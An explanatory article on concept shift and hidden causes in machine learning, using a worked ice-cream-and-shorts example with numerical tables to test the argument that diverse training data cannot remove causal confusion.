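# Hidden causes, concept shift and the limits of diverse training data

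## The terms: domains, kinds of shift and hidden causes

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome from regularities in past examples, and some of those regularities hold only in the places the examples came from. For example, the owner of a seafront kiosk might want to predict which passers-by will buy ice cream, and record only whether each person is wearing shorts and whether they buy. People wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out, so a model trained on these records will learn to associate shorts with ice cream and will predict well at that kiosk. In a colder, greyer town, where most people in shorts are runners, the same model will predict too many sales.

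The obvious remedy is to collect records from many towns, including grey ones. Doubts about this remedy go back to a remark by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. After one of their theorems, they noted that the model ordinary training produces depends on the mix of domains in its data. Kirk and Krueger (2022) developed this into a general argument about large models in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, with shorts and ice cream as their worked example.

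### Domains and two kinds of shift

A *domain* is the set of conditions under which a body of data was collected, such as a hospital, a website or, here, a town with its kiosk. Another common term is "environment". The data have *domain labels* if each record includes the name of its town and the learner can use that name. *Pooled data* are the records of all the towns merged into one file, without the town names.

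X stands for the inputs, here just the clothing, and Y for the outcome, here whether the person buys. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, or how common shorts are at the kiosk. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is the chance that a person buys, given their clothing. It has two values, one for people in shorts and one for everyone else, and a model with only this input can learn at most those two.

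Suppose two surveyors work the same promenade on the same days, and one of them mostly stops people in shorts. Her file contains far more people in shorts than her colleague's, but a person in shorts is equally likely to buy in both files. This is *covariate shift*, in which P(X) differs but P(Y|X) does not. According to Krueger and colleagues, it can still do harm when training data are limited, when the data have gaps in coverage, or when the model has the wrong form. If the problem is too few examples, adding more will fix it, because the records in both files are evidence about the same P(Y|X).

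In the grey town, a person in shorts is less likely to buy than a person in shorts on the sunny seafront, so P(Y|X) itself has changed. This is *concept shift*. Records from one town, however many there are, give wrong predictions for the other, and a model whose only input is clothing cannot be right in both.

### How a hidden cause produces concept shift

All of this can happen even if tastes are the same in every town. Suppose the chance of buying ice cream depends in the same way everywhere on the sun and perhaps a little on clothing (someone in shorts is already cooler, and may want ice cream slightly less). The sun is then a *hidden cause*, a variable that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. The usual letter for it is Z, though some papers use U.

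In the kiosk's records, the chance that a person in shorts buys ice cream is an average of the chance in sun and the chance under cloud, weighted by the share of shorts-wearers out in each kind of weather. Both chances are the same in every town, but the weights differ. In the grey town, a larger share of the people in shorts are out under cloud, so the average is closer to the lower chance. The rule that links clothing alone to ice cream therefore changes between towns, even though the rule that links sun and clothing to ice cream stays the same.

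Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, state this as a proposition about a hidden variable that affects both an input and the outcome. If only the distribution of that variable changes, P(Y|X) may change, but the effect of the input at each fixed value of the variable stays the same. In their example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If a hospital's patients become sicker overall, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works exactly as before on any given kind of patient. They add that the *average* effect of the treatment changes too, because it is an average over a different set of patients. Replacing correlations with causal effects is therefore not enough, because the effect that stays the same is the one with severity held constant, and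 severity was not recorded.

The kind of shift also depends on what the hidden variable affects, and *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) goes through the possibilities. If the sun affected only what people wear, and appetite for ice cream depended on clothing alone, a grey town would have fewer people in shorts but the same P(Y|X), which is pure covariate shift. When the hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, several shifts can occur together. The grey town then has fewer people in shorts and fewer sales, and shorts are a weaker sign of a sale. On days with the same weather, the joint pattern of clothing and purchases is the same in all towns, but we can't see this in data that doesn't record the weather.

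A variable that affects both an input and the outcome is a *confounder*, and it makes the two correlate even when neither causes the other. The sun is a confounder, and it is why shorts predict sales. But a hidden cause can produce concept shift without being a confounder. If the owner halves the price on some days without recording it, the discount affects sales but not clothing. P(Y|X) will still differ between two kiosks if one discounts more often than the other.

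The hidden variable can also sit between the input and the outcome. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a well-known model for predicting death from pneumonia, which developers meant to use in deciding whom to admit to hospital. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in its data because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The records did not include intensive care, and the prediction of low risk was dangerous for patients not yet admitted. The two settings differ in admission policy, which determines how the hidden variable (intensive care) responds to the input (asthma). If the records had included intensive care, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable under a change of policy.

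### Spurious correlations and causal confusion

Most people would call the link between shorts and ice cream spurious, but the word has two meanings, and a correlation can fit one without fitting the other. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, uses this sense when it describes a relationship as coincidental or confounded by an external variable. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers and found that researchers judged a correlation by whether it carries over to new data in 126 of them, and used a causal definition in only 12.

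Their example of the difference is the moon. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow its phases, so a statistician would call the correlation between them spurious, but it is dependable enough to predict tides. The argument about diverse data uses the machine-learning sense, in which a *spurious correlation* helps prediction on the training data but is not stable across domains. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on which domains are considered. For example, shorts are a good predictor of ice cream among equally sunny towns with similar inhabitants. Bell and Wang make the fair complaint that researchers rarely specify the new conditions under which a correlation has to hold, and they point out that no correlation would hold under all conceivable conditions.

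The causal sense matters again when someone acts on a prediction. If an owner sees in the records that ice cream sales rise when people wear shorts, and so hands out free shorts, the owner won't sell more ice cream as a result. Treating a correlation as a cause in this way is called *causal confusion*. A model that does this can still predict very well as long as people dress for the weather and nobody interferes.

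### Ordinary training and invariant predictors

Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples from all domains. Every example has equal weight, so a town that supplies more records has more influence on the result. With the usual loss functions, the best model for the pooled clothing records gives a person in shorts the average purchase rate of all shorts-wearers in the pool, which may not be the true rate in any of the towns.

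Pooling data from different domains can even reverse a relationship. Reddy and colleagues simulated several domains that differed in the average level of a hidden confounder. The outcome rose with the input within each domain, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards, an example of Simpson's paradox.

An *invariant predictor* is one whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every domain. Krueger and colleagues define it this way: if a model relies on some summary of X, the probability of Y given that summary must be equal in all the domains under consideration. When sunshine varies between towns, no predictor based on clothing alone is invariant, because the probability that someone in shorts buys ice cream differs from town to town. A model that ignored clothing and gave everyone the same chance would not be invariant either, since total sales also vary with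 the sun. If the weather were among the inputs, the fixed rule linking sun and clothing to ice cream would be an invariant predictor.

Invariance and causation are closely related but different. Krueger and colleagues note that invariant prediction can sometimes use relationships that are not causal, but that deciding how to intervene requires a causal model. The relationship between tides and bright nights, for example, would be invariant but not causal, so brightening the night would not change the tides.

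### An older name: hidden context

Researchers met the problem decades ago in data that arrive over time. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond incremental processing*, observed that a low barometer reading sometimes means rain, and that good indicators of rain can become poor ones for months after a volcanic eruption. They and others called such changes *concept drift*. Widmer and Kubat (1994), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced drift to changes in "hidden context", their term for circumstances that the learner could not observe. They noted that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. They also gave a practical example, a program that moved work from overloaded computers to idle ones. Its only inputs were the lengths of the queues for processors and disks, but the queue length that amounted to overload depended on the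 kind of work the machines were doing.

The terms "real" and "virtual" drift have changed meaning, which can confuse anyone who reads both older and newer papers. In an earlier paper, *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat defined real drift as a change in the world and virtual drift as a change only in the computer's model of the world, for instance because the inputs leave out a relevant feature. In Barboza and colleagues' later classification, virtual drift is a change in P(X) and real drift is a change in P(Y|X), and a shift in a confounder counts as real. The ice cream model's trouble in the grey town is therefore virtual drift by the 1993 definition and real drift by the current one. The terms "covariate shift" and "concept shift" avoid this ambiguity.

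Widmer and Kubat's programs relied only on a window of recent examples, and stored old rules in case an old context returned. Harries, Sammut and Horn, in *Extracting Hidden Context*, came closer to the present problem. They pointed out that a large historical database may mix several contexts without recording which record belongs to which. Programs that learn from the whole database at once treat it as homogeneous. Their own program searched for stretches of time within which a single rule held. Both approaches need the examples to be ordered so that neighbours probably share a context, and a shuffled file of records from many towns has no such order.

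### Three meanings of "more data"

"More data" can mean more examples from the same domains. For the kiosks, this is another summer of records from the same towns in the same proportions. These records make the estimate of the pooled purchase rate more precise, but it still converges to the same value. Kirk and Krueger make this point, and few people would dispute it.

It can also mean recording more variables per example. If the owners start noting the weather, the hidden cause becomes an input. A difference in sunshine between towns is then a difference in P(X), so the concept shift becomes covariate shift, and records from every town can again be used to learn a single rule. Noting the town's name helps less. It allows a separate purchase rate for each town, but the records still don't show whether it was sunny for a particular customer. Noting who wore sunglasses would provide a *proxy*,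 an observed variable that carries information about the hidden one.

The dispute is about the remaining meaning, which is more domains. *Data diversity* is the number and variety of domains and conditions in a training set, as distinct from its size. Adding grey towns, mountain towns and tropical towns to the kiosk records increases it. Each addition changes the mix of weather in the pool, and therefore the pooled purchase rate, but the records still contain only clothing and sales.

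## The argument step by step, with numbers

Whether more domains help depends on what a model learns from a mixture of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues follow Theorem 2 with a remark about the mix of domains, which they illustrate with handwritten digits in red or green. Colour matches the digit's class 80% of the time in the first training domain and 90% in the second, so it matches 85% of the time in a pool with equal parts of each. If the first domain supplied nine tenths of the pool, the figure would be 81%, and a model that relied on colour would learn a weaker link between colour and class.

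Krueger and Kirk's later post describes its argument as "loosely adapted" from this remark, but it changes the example and adds a hidden variable, Z. The remark has no hidden variable, and the theorem before it assumes that the learner observes every cause of the outcome. In the digit pictures, shape has the same relationship to the class in every domain, so a model can ignore colour and use shape. At the kiosks, clothing is the only input, and the stable relationship involves the weather, which nobody recorded. This makes the problem harder, because the model has no stable input to switch to.

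### Two towns and a pool

Kirk and Krueger put two numbers on the ice cream example. With X = 1 for shorts, Y = 1 for a purchase and Z = 1 for sun, they are:

P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1) = 0.90

P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=0) = 0.25

So a person in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.90 on sunny days and 0.25 on other days. To work out what a model would learn, we need two more assumptions that are not in the post. First, in every town, 80% of people wear shorts on sunny days and 20% on other days. Second, shorts have no effect on buying, so people in other clothes buy with the same probabilities.

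In a town that is sunny 80% of the time, 80 out of 100 passers-by are in the sun, and 64 of those wear shorts. The other 20 are under cloud, and 4 of those wear shorts. So 64 of the 68 people in shorts are in the sun, and P(Y=1|X=1) is (64 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.25) / 68, or 0.86.

In a grey town that is sunny 20% of the time, 16 of the 20 people out in the sun wear shorts, and 16 of the 80 people under cloud do too. So only half of the people in shorts are in the sun, and P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.575.

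If we merge equal numbers of records from the two towns, 80 of every 100 people in shorts in the pool were in the sun, so ERM learns a pooled rate of 0.77. This is 9 points too low for the sunny town and almost 20 points too high for the grey one, although both towns are in the training data. It would be exactly right for a town that is sunny half the time, even if no record came from there.

### Changing the mixture

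The prediction moves with the grey town's share of the pool:

| Grey town's share of the records | Predicted chance for a person in shorts | Predicted chance for anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 | 0.575 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.575 | 0.29 |

Suppose the owner wants to open a kiosk in the grey town, where the true figure for a person in shorts is 0.575. A model trained without any records from that town predicts 0.86. If the grey town supplies a tenth of the records, the model predicts 0.85. Even at nine tenths, the prediction is about 5 points too high. Kirk and Krueger make the general point that including the target location in the training set is not enough, even with unlimited data, because records from other places pull the average away from the target's true figure.

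Adding more examples doesn't change the figures in the table. With 100 people in shorts from an equal pool, the observed purchase rate would typically differ from 0.77 by about 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 it would differ by about 0.4 percentage points. The difference between 0.77 and the grey town's 0.575 stays the same.

Training on a more diverse set of towns may not change the model either. If people dress for the weather in the same way everywhere and each town supplies the same number of records, the pooled rate depends only on the towns' average share of sunny days. If we replaced the two towns with ten, spread evenly from almost always grey to almost always sunny, the average would still be 50% and ERM would still learn 0.77.

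Diverse training data reduces the worst error in this example but doesn't remove it. A model trained only on the sunny town misses by 29 points in the grey one, whereas a model trained on the equal pool misses by 20 at most. An owner who doesn't know where the next kiosk will be would sensibly prefer the pool.

### A slip in the formula

To get the chance that a person in shorts buys, Kirk and Krueger's post averages the two chances, 0.90 and 0.25, with P(Z=1) and P(Z=0) as the weights:

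0.90 × P(Z=1) + 0.25 × P(Z=0)

The weights are wrong because P(Z=1) is how often it is sunny, and people in shorts are out in the sun more often than people in general. A predictor learns from the records of people in shorts, so the right weights are P(Z=1|X=1) and P(Z=0|X=1), the shares of those people who are in the sun and under cloud. The weight on sun should be 0.94 instead of 0.80 in the sunny town, and 0.50 instead of 0.20 in the grey town.

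*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct form in different notation, with U for the hidden cause and Z for the domain. Its best predictor for a domain averages over U, weighted by the probability of U given both the inputs and the domain.

The expression in the post instead gives the share of people who would buy if someone made everybody wear shorts, whatever the weather. This is written P(Y|do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. Putting shorts on people does not change the weather, so the weights are the ordinary shares of sunny and grey days. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, start from the same formula when they estimate causal effects in a new domain.

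For the two towns, the post's expression gives 0.77 and 0.38. These are the towns' overall purchase rates, because wearing shorts doesn't affect whether anyone buys. They equal the two predictions from the equal pool only by coincidence, because the example uses round numbers. The post's expression would equal P(Y=1|X=1) if people ignored the weather when they dressed, but then shorts would give the model no information about the sun.

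Kirk and Krueger's conclusion still holds after the correction, because the chance that a person in shorts buys still differs between the towns. The difference is 29 percentage points with the right weights, compared with 39 with theirs. Clothing gives some information about the weather, which makes up for part of what the records leave out.

The correction also makes one of their conditions stricter. They write that a model trained with ERM will predict well in a new place if it is as sunny as the average training location. This is true only if people there also dress for the weather as they do in the training locations. For example, a town could be sunny half the time, like the equal pool, but have so many runners that half of the people out on grey days wear shorts. P(Y=1|X=1) would then be 0.65, but the model would still predict 0.77.

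The slip shows that even the interventional quantity P(Y|do(X)) varies with the climate, much as the average effect of a treatment varies with how ill a hospital's patients are. In the example so far, the *effect* of shorts is the same in both towns only because it is zero in every weather. Suppose instead that people in other clothes bought with probability 0.95 in the sun, so that shorts lowered the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points in sun and by nothing under cloud. The average effect of shorts would then be −4 points in the sunny town and −1 point in the grey one. But P(Y|X,Z), the chance of a purchase given both clothing and weather, would still be the same in both towns.

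### Why a better training method cannot fix the predictions

The wrong predictions are not specific to ERM, though Kirk and Krueger present the problem as a flaw in it. Any predictor whose only input is clothing gives one number for a person in shorts, but the correct number is 0.86 in one town and 0.575 in the other. The smallest possible worst-case error comes from predicting 0.72, which is 14 points off in both towns. Other training methods, including the one Krueger and colleagues propose, can only choose a different compromise. Domain labels during training don't help either if the model's input doesn't identify the town when it makes a prediction.

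How much the error matters depends on what the owner does with the prediction. If the owner needs to know how many tubs to order, an error of 20 points is expensive. If the owner only wants a guess of "will buy" or "won't buy" for each person, some of the error disappears. The model trained on the equal pool guesses "will buy" for people in shorts and "won't buy" for everyone else. In the grey town, these are the best possible guesses from clothing, so the concept shift doesn't reduce accuracy there. In the sunny town, even people in other clothes buy more often than not (0.575), so the model's guesses are right 72% of the time, while the best possible guesses would be right 77% of the time. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss most or all of a concept shift.

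### Wrong predictions and wrong advice

Suppose the owner, who has only observed passers-by so far, now uses the pooled model to decide how to increase sales. The model predicts a 0.38 probability of a sale to a person in other clothes and 0.77 to a person in shorts, so shorts seem to double the chance of a sale. The owner hands out free shorts to everyone in both towns. Before the handout, about 57 of every 100 passers-by bought ice cream. The model predicts that 77 of every 100 will buy it once everyone is wearing shorts, but the number stays at about 57 because shorts have no causal effect on sales.

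This failure and the wrong predictions in a new place can each occur without the other. If both towns were sunny half the time, the model's 0.77 would be correct in both as long as people chose their own clothes, but giving away shorts would still waste money. If the only hidden cause were the unrecorded discount, predictions would be wrong at some kiosks, but shorts would not falsely appear to have an effect.

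Kirk and Krueger write that without domain labels, ERM can never learn a model free of causal confusion. They also treat domain labels as a way to observe Z, but knowing the town is not the same as knowing the weather. Learning a separate rate for each town corrects the wrong predictions there, but not the wrong advice. Within the sunny town alone, the correct rates are 0.575 for people in other clothes and 0.86 for people in shorts, and the whole difference still comes from the weather.

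Acting on a prediction can also create a concept shift. After the handout everyone wears shorts, so shorts no longer indicate the weather, and the purchase rate among people in shorts falls from 0.77 to 0.575 across the two towns. The climate and people's tastes have not changed. A model that was accurate on average over the pool has become inaccurate because somebody acted on its predictions. This is why Kirk and Krueger worry most about models that learn from fixed records and then make decisions.

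Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues give an example with more at stake than free shorts, in which doctors tend to give an experimental drug only to patients in poor health. Someone who simply compared survival rates might withhold the drug even if it works. A randomised trial avoids this mistake because it breaks the link between health and treatment. In a randomised trial of shorts in the sunny town, the purchase rate would be 0.77 with and without them. The trial would correctly find no effect, but 0.77 would still be the wrong sales forecast for the grey town.

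Kirk and Krueger acknowledge that a correct causal model of shorts and ice cream might predict poorly. On the equal pool, a model that treats shorts as irrelevant, and so gives everyone the same chance, has an average squared error of 0.244, compared with 0.206 for a model that uses clothing. ERM therefore selects the model that uses clothing, which is the right choice if nobody is going to hand out shorts.

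### What the argument assumes

The argument that pooling gives wrong predictions depends on four premises: some cause of the outcome is hidden, its distribution varies between domains, the model has no domain labels, and the inputs do not reveal the hidden cause. In an example from Rahiminasab and colleagues, several manufacturers build drones, and the unobserved quality of their work changes both measurable features, such as battery mass, and how those features affect flight speed and hovering time. All four premises would hold if someone merged the data on all the drones without the makers' names and the measured features did not reveal that quality.

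Kirk and Krueger tie the first premise to training loss. They argue that a model cannot reach zero loss when causes are hidden, and that zero loss might have been a sign of a perfect causal model. In the kiosk example, though, a rule can be stable without zero loss. If the weather were recorded, the average squared error on the equal pool would fall from 0.206 to 0.139 and no further, because even on a sunny day one person in ten doesn't buy. The rule linking clothing and weather to purchases would still be the same in every town. Unpredictable behaviour therefore doesn't weaken the case of the argument's opponents, as long as its frequency does not change from place to place.

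The second premise is hard to check. According to *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025), covariate shift can be identified from data, but a shift in the relationship between inputs and outcome is not inherently identifiable. Suppose an owner who has not yet sold anything in a new town counts how many people wear shorts and gets 32%. The grey town has the same figure, and a person in shorts there buys with probability 0.575. But a town that is sunny 80% of the time would also give 32% if 40% of people wore shorts in the sun and nobody did under cloud. Everyone in shorts would then be out in the sun, so the right prediction would be 0.90. The owner cannot tell from the count alone which prediction to use.

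Sales records labeled by town would show that the rates differ, but they wouldn't prove that a hidden cause is responsible. The difference could also come from how people got into the records. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) contrasts the two explanations in a simple case where one observed variable influences another. If a hidden cause of the second variable shifts, the distribution of the second given the first changes, but the distribution of the first does not. If the change is instead in which cases enter the data, and this selection depends on the second variable, both distributions change. At the kiosks, a seller who often forgot to record people who bought nothing would raise the recorded purchase rate without any change in the weather.

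Kirk and Krueger also assume, without stating it, that everything except the hidden cause works in the same way everywhere. Rahiminasab and colleagues call this the "latent shift" assumption, under which the distributions of the inputs and the outcome, given the hidden cause, are the same in all domains. The town full of runners breaks it, because people there dress differently on grey days. Recording the weather would still correct the predictions in that town, since runners buy ice cream at the same rates as everyone else. If tastes differed as well, P(Y|X,Z) would change from town to town, and recording the weather would not be enough. That would strengthen the argument against relying on diverse data, but it would also make recording the hidden cause a weaker remedy.

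The premise that the inputs do not reveal the hidden cause can hold to different degrees. Even shorts reveal something about the weather, and the more they reveal, the closer the two towns' rates are. If 95% of people wore shorts in the sun and 5% did under cloud, the rates for a person in shorts would be 0.89 in the sunny town and 0.79 in the grey one, a difference of 10 points instead of 29. If everyone wore shorts in the sun and nobody did otherwise, both rates would be 0.90 and the concept shift would vanish, even though the weather was still missing from the records.

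## When the inputs reveal the hidden cause

Kirk and Krueger assume that the inputs do not reveal the hidden cause. For large models, this is the premise most open to doubt. The kiosk records hold only one fact about each person, but a photograph might also show sunglasses, shadows on the pavement and the name of the town on a litter bin, and a network could use these to infer the hidden cause.

### What ERM learns from a pool

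Take all the records in a pool that have the same input x. Some come from one domain and some from another, so the outcome rate among them is an average of the domains' own rates, weighted by how many of these records each domain supplied:

P_pool(Y|x) = Σ_d P(d|x) × P_d(Y|x)

Here P_d(Y|x) is the correct answer in domain d, and P(d|x) is the probability that a record with input x came from d. It depends on how much of the pool d supplied and how common x is in d. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM learns this average. When the two towns supply equal shares of the pool, 68 of every 100 people in shorts come from the sunny town, so the formula gives 0.68 × 0.86 + 0.32 × 0.575, the same 0.77 as before.

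If x occurs in only one domain, that domain gets all the weight and ERM learns its correct answer, even without domain labels. If x is equally common in every domain, ERM blends the domains' answers in proportion to their shares of the pool. Most real inputs fall between these two cases.

*Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) uses similar weights to combine existing predictors, one from each domain. It proves that averaging the predictors with fixed weights can fail even in very simple cases, while weights that change with x give good results on any mixture of the domains. But for numerical predictions, the guarantee weakens as P(Y|x) in the new domain differs more from P(Y|x) in the old ones.

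In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), Zhu, Deng and colleagues study both ends of this range ("posterior drift" is their term for concept shift). One end is a set of sentences that several people rated as positive or negative. Two of five raters found "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life" very positive, two found it somewhat positive and one found it very negative. If each rater is a domain, the sentence cannot reveal the domain, because all five read the same words. The other end is a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A single picture is enough to reveal its style, and the correct label for a dog is "dog" in all four styles. Adding the style of each picture to the input of the largest CLIP model (a network trained on images and captions) left its accuracy unchanged at 98.6%. Many standard image benchmarks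 resemble the second case, which helps to explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat on them.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that knowing the domain raises accuracy by at least γε/2. Here γ is the smallest margin by which the best answer beats the second best, and ε is the chance that two domains, drawn at random for the same input, have different best answers. For guesses of "will buy" or "won't buy" at the kiosks, γ is 0.15 and ε is 0.22, so the minimum gain is 1.6 percentage points, compared with an actual gain of 2.4.

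The name on the litter bin reveals the domain, and sharp shadows reveal the hidden cause. Either would remove the error in the training towns, but only the shadows help in a new town, because the model has no separate rate for that town.

### A proxy that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the owners also record sunglasses, and that 90% of people wear them in the sun and 10% under cloud, whatever their clothes and whatever the town. Sunglasses are then a proxy that matches the weather 90% of the time. The correct predictions for people in shorts become:

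| Person in shorts | Sunny town | Grey town | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses not recorded | 0.86 | 0.575 | 0.29 |
| 90% proxy, wearing sunglasses | 0.90 | 0.835 | 0.06 |
| 90% proxy, no sunglasses | 0.67 | 0.315 | 0.35 |
| 99% proxy, wearing sunglasses | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.006 |
| 99% proxy, no sunglasses | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The 90% proxy almost closes the gap for people in sunglasses but widens it for everyone else in shorts. Before we know what someone is wearing, the odds of sun are 4 to 1 in the sunny town and 1 to 4 in the grey one. Shorts are four times as common in the sun, so seeing them multiplies both odds by 4, giving 16 to 1 and 1 to 1. Seeing sunglasses as well multiplies the odds by another 9, giving 144 to 1 and 9 to 1. Sun is then very likely in both towns, so the climate hardly matters.

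A person in shorts without sunglasses gives conflicting evidence. The missing sunglasses divide the odds by 9, which leaves 16 to 9 in the sunny town and 1 to 9 in the grey one. The two clues nearly cancel, so the best guess about the weather depends mostly on the local climate, which differs between the towns. In this example, a proxy has to be about 94% accurate before it narrows the gap for everybody in shorts.

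Even the weaker proxy reduces the pooled model's average error for people in shorts, from 20 points to 9 in the grey town and from 9 to 4 in the sunny town. But for people in the sunny town who wear shorts and no sunglasses, the model predicts 0.45 when the correct figure is 0.67, an error of 22 points. Reddy and colleagues prove that adding an informative variable reduces concept shift, but their measure is an average over all inputs, so it can fall while the shift grows for some people. They also conclude that no finite set of proxies fully removes the ambiguity.

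### Can a network work out the weather for itself?

Commenters on the 2022 post objected to its assumption that a model can use only the recorded variables. One wrote that a deep network can discover a variable that nobody recorded, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. Another suggested that a model could do this with web text by learning the features of a site from pages that show their source, then using those features to estimate the source of pages that don't.

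The authors replied that a network trained on fixed data can infer possible hidden variables, but cannot determine which variables, or which of their values, are right without domain labels or data from interventions. The first commenter had conceded that people can infer a hidden cause without being able to change it, as Mendel inferred hereditary factors long before anyone could edit a gene. The authors answered that Mendel needed interventions even to infer those factors, since he chose which plants to cross.

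If the inputs are rich enough, the commenters are right about prediction in the training domains. The network only has to match the purchase rate for each input. The mixture formula gives that rate whatever the network's internal variables represent, so the network doesn't have to identify the hidden cause as the sun. But if clothing is the only input, the network must predict the same purchase rate for everyone in shorts, even if one of its internal variables represents sunshine.

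Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data cannot, in general, show which features to trust in a new domain. Their example pools two domains of equal size, with two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. In the pool, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. The data could have come from domains where the first feature matches 75% of the time in both, while the second matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. They could also have come from domains where the second feature matches 85% of the time in both, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both possibilities produce exactly the same pooled table, so collecting more pooled data would not show which feature is stable across domains.

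They also tested this on two datasets of coloured digits. In one, the digit's shape had the stable link to the label, and in the other, its colour did. In each test set, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which guesses the domains from the errors of a first model, scored 67% when shape was stable and 18% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which uses labelled domains and looks for a predictor that works in all of them, scored 66% and 85%. EIIL had a built-in bias towards shape, which was correct for only one of the datasets.

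"Never" is still too strong. Lin and colleagues accept that extra assumptions can settle the matter, and theorems about proxies show that hidden causes can be identified under such assumptions. Something must be added to the data, but it doesn't have to be a domain label or an experiment.

The reply is stronger for decisions, as the sunglasses show. In the equal pool, a person in shorts is 39 points more likely to buy than someone in other clothes, although shorts have no effect. Comparing only people who match on sunglasses cuts this false effect to 18 points with the 90% proxy and to 2 with the 99% proxy, so the owner is much less likely to waste money on free shorts. But among people in shorts, those with sunglasses are more likely to buy than those without, by 43 points with the 90% proxy and 62 with the 99% proxy. Treating this difference as causal would lead the owner to give away sunglasses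 instead.

The more closely a proxy tracks the hidden cause, the more it looks like a cause itself. The records fit two explanations equally well: sunglasses make people want ice cream, or sunny weather makes people wear sunglasses and want ice cream. To distinguish between them, a network needs information beyond the records, such as an experiment or text about what sunglasses are for.

A network can also infer the right hidden variables but fail to use them. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reports experiments with transformers, the type of network behind language models, on simple tasks whose hidden variables the researchers knew. They added a bottleneck that pushed the network to infer those variables before predicting. The network often inferred them correctly, but its predictions did not improve on familiar or shifted tasks.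 When the researchers replaced the prediction step with the known correct one, performance on shifted tasks often improved considerably. The commenters' objection therefore holds only if the network both infers the hidden cause and uses it correctly.

### Reading several examples from one domain

One person in shorts is only weak evidence about a town, so it helps to see ten people. In the sunny town 68% of people wear shorts, compared with 32% in the grey town. If seven of the last ten passers-by wore shorts, and they came on different days, the evidence favours the sunny town by about 20 to 1. If all ten instead came on the same afternoon, the evidence favours sun over cloud by 256 to 1, and that ratio is the same in any town where people dress for the weather in the same way. A group of examples can therefore reveal either the domain or the hidden cause, depending on what the examples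 have in common.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, built a training method on this idea. At each step they pick one domain, draw a sequence of examples from it, and train a transformer to predict each label from its input and the earlier inputs, but not the earlier labels. At test time it receives unlabelled inputs from a new domain as they arrive. Gupta and colleagues prove that with no context the model behaves like ordinary ERM on the pool. With a long enough context from a training domain, it matches the best predictor for that domain, provided the context reveals what distinguishes it. Their proof for new domains needs stronger assumptions, including that the new domain is similar enough to a training domain.

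The gains in their experiments came from more than one source. On handwritten characters, where each writer is a domain, ERM reached 79.3% on new writers. Their model reached 78.7% with no context and 87.2% after seeing 25 characters by the same writer. On tissue images from different hospitals, their model scored 92.0% with no context, against 68.6% for ERM, so context at test time can't explain that gain. Adding 25 images of context lowered the score slightly, to 90.7%.

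Gupta and colleagues then trained a version on sequences that mixed all the domains. Its accuracy on handwriting with 25 characters of context fell to 81.1%, but it did as well as the original on the hospital images. Most of the benefit for handwriting therefore depended on knowing during training which examples belonged together, which is a form of domain label. Some data are already grouped in this way. The sentences of a document share an author and a subject, and a language model reads them in order.

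In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues give two conditions that must hold for context to help. The context must reveal something about the domain that the single input does not, and the domain must matter for the outcome once the input is known. Pictures in clearly different styles fail the first condition, because a single picture already reveals its domain. The second condition always fails under pure covariate shift. It also failed on a dataset of household objects, where even the true domain label did not improve predictions.

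Meeting both conditions isn't enough if the new domain is too unlike the old ones. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in every season except winter. With context, its squared error was 2.09 in the familiar seasons and 5.7 in winter. That was hardly better than a model without context, whose winter error was 6.08. A detector based on the context could still recognize winter as new, and separated it from the other seasons perfectly. The same kind of detector using single inputs did little better than chance.

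Context has given modest gains where the link between inputs and outcomes differs from person to person. Zhu and colleagues predicted the star ratings of product reviews and let the model read 20 other reviews by the same person, without the ratings. Average accuracy on new reviewers rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. In their test on rated sentences, adding facts such as the rater's age raised accuracy from 49% to 90%. The larger gain is somewhat doubtful, because another method given the same facts reached only 54%.

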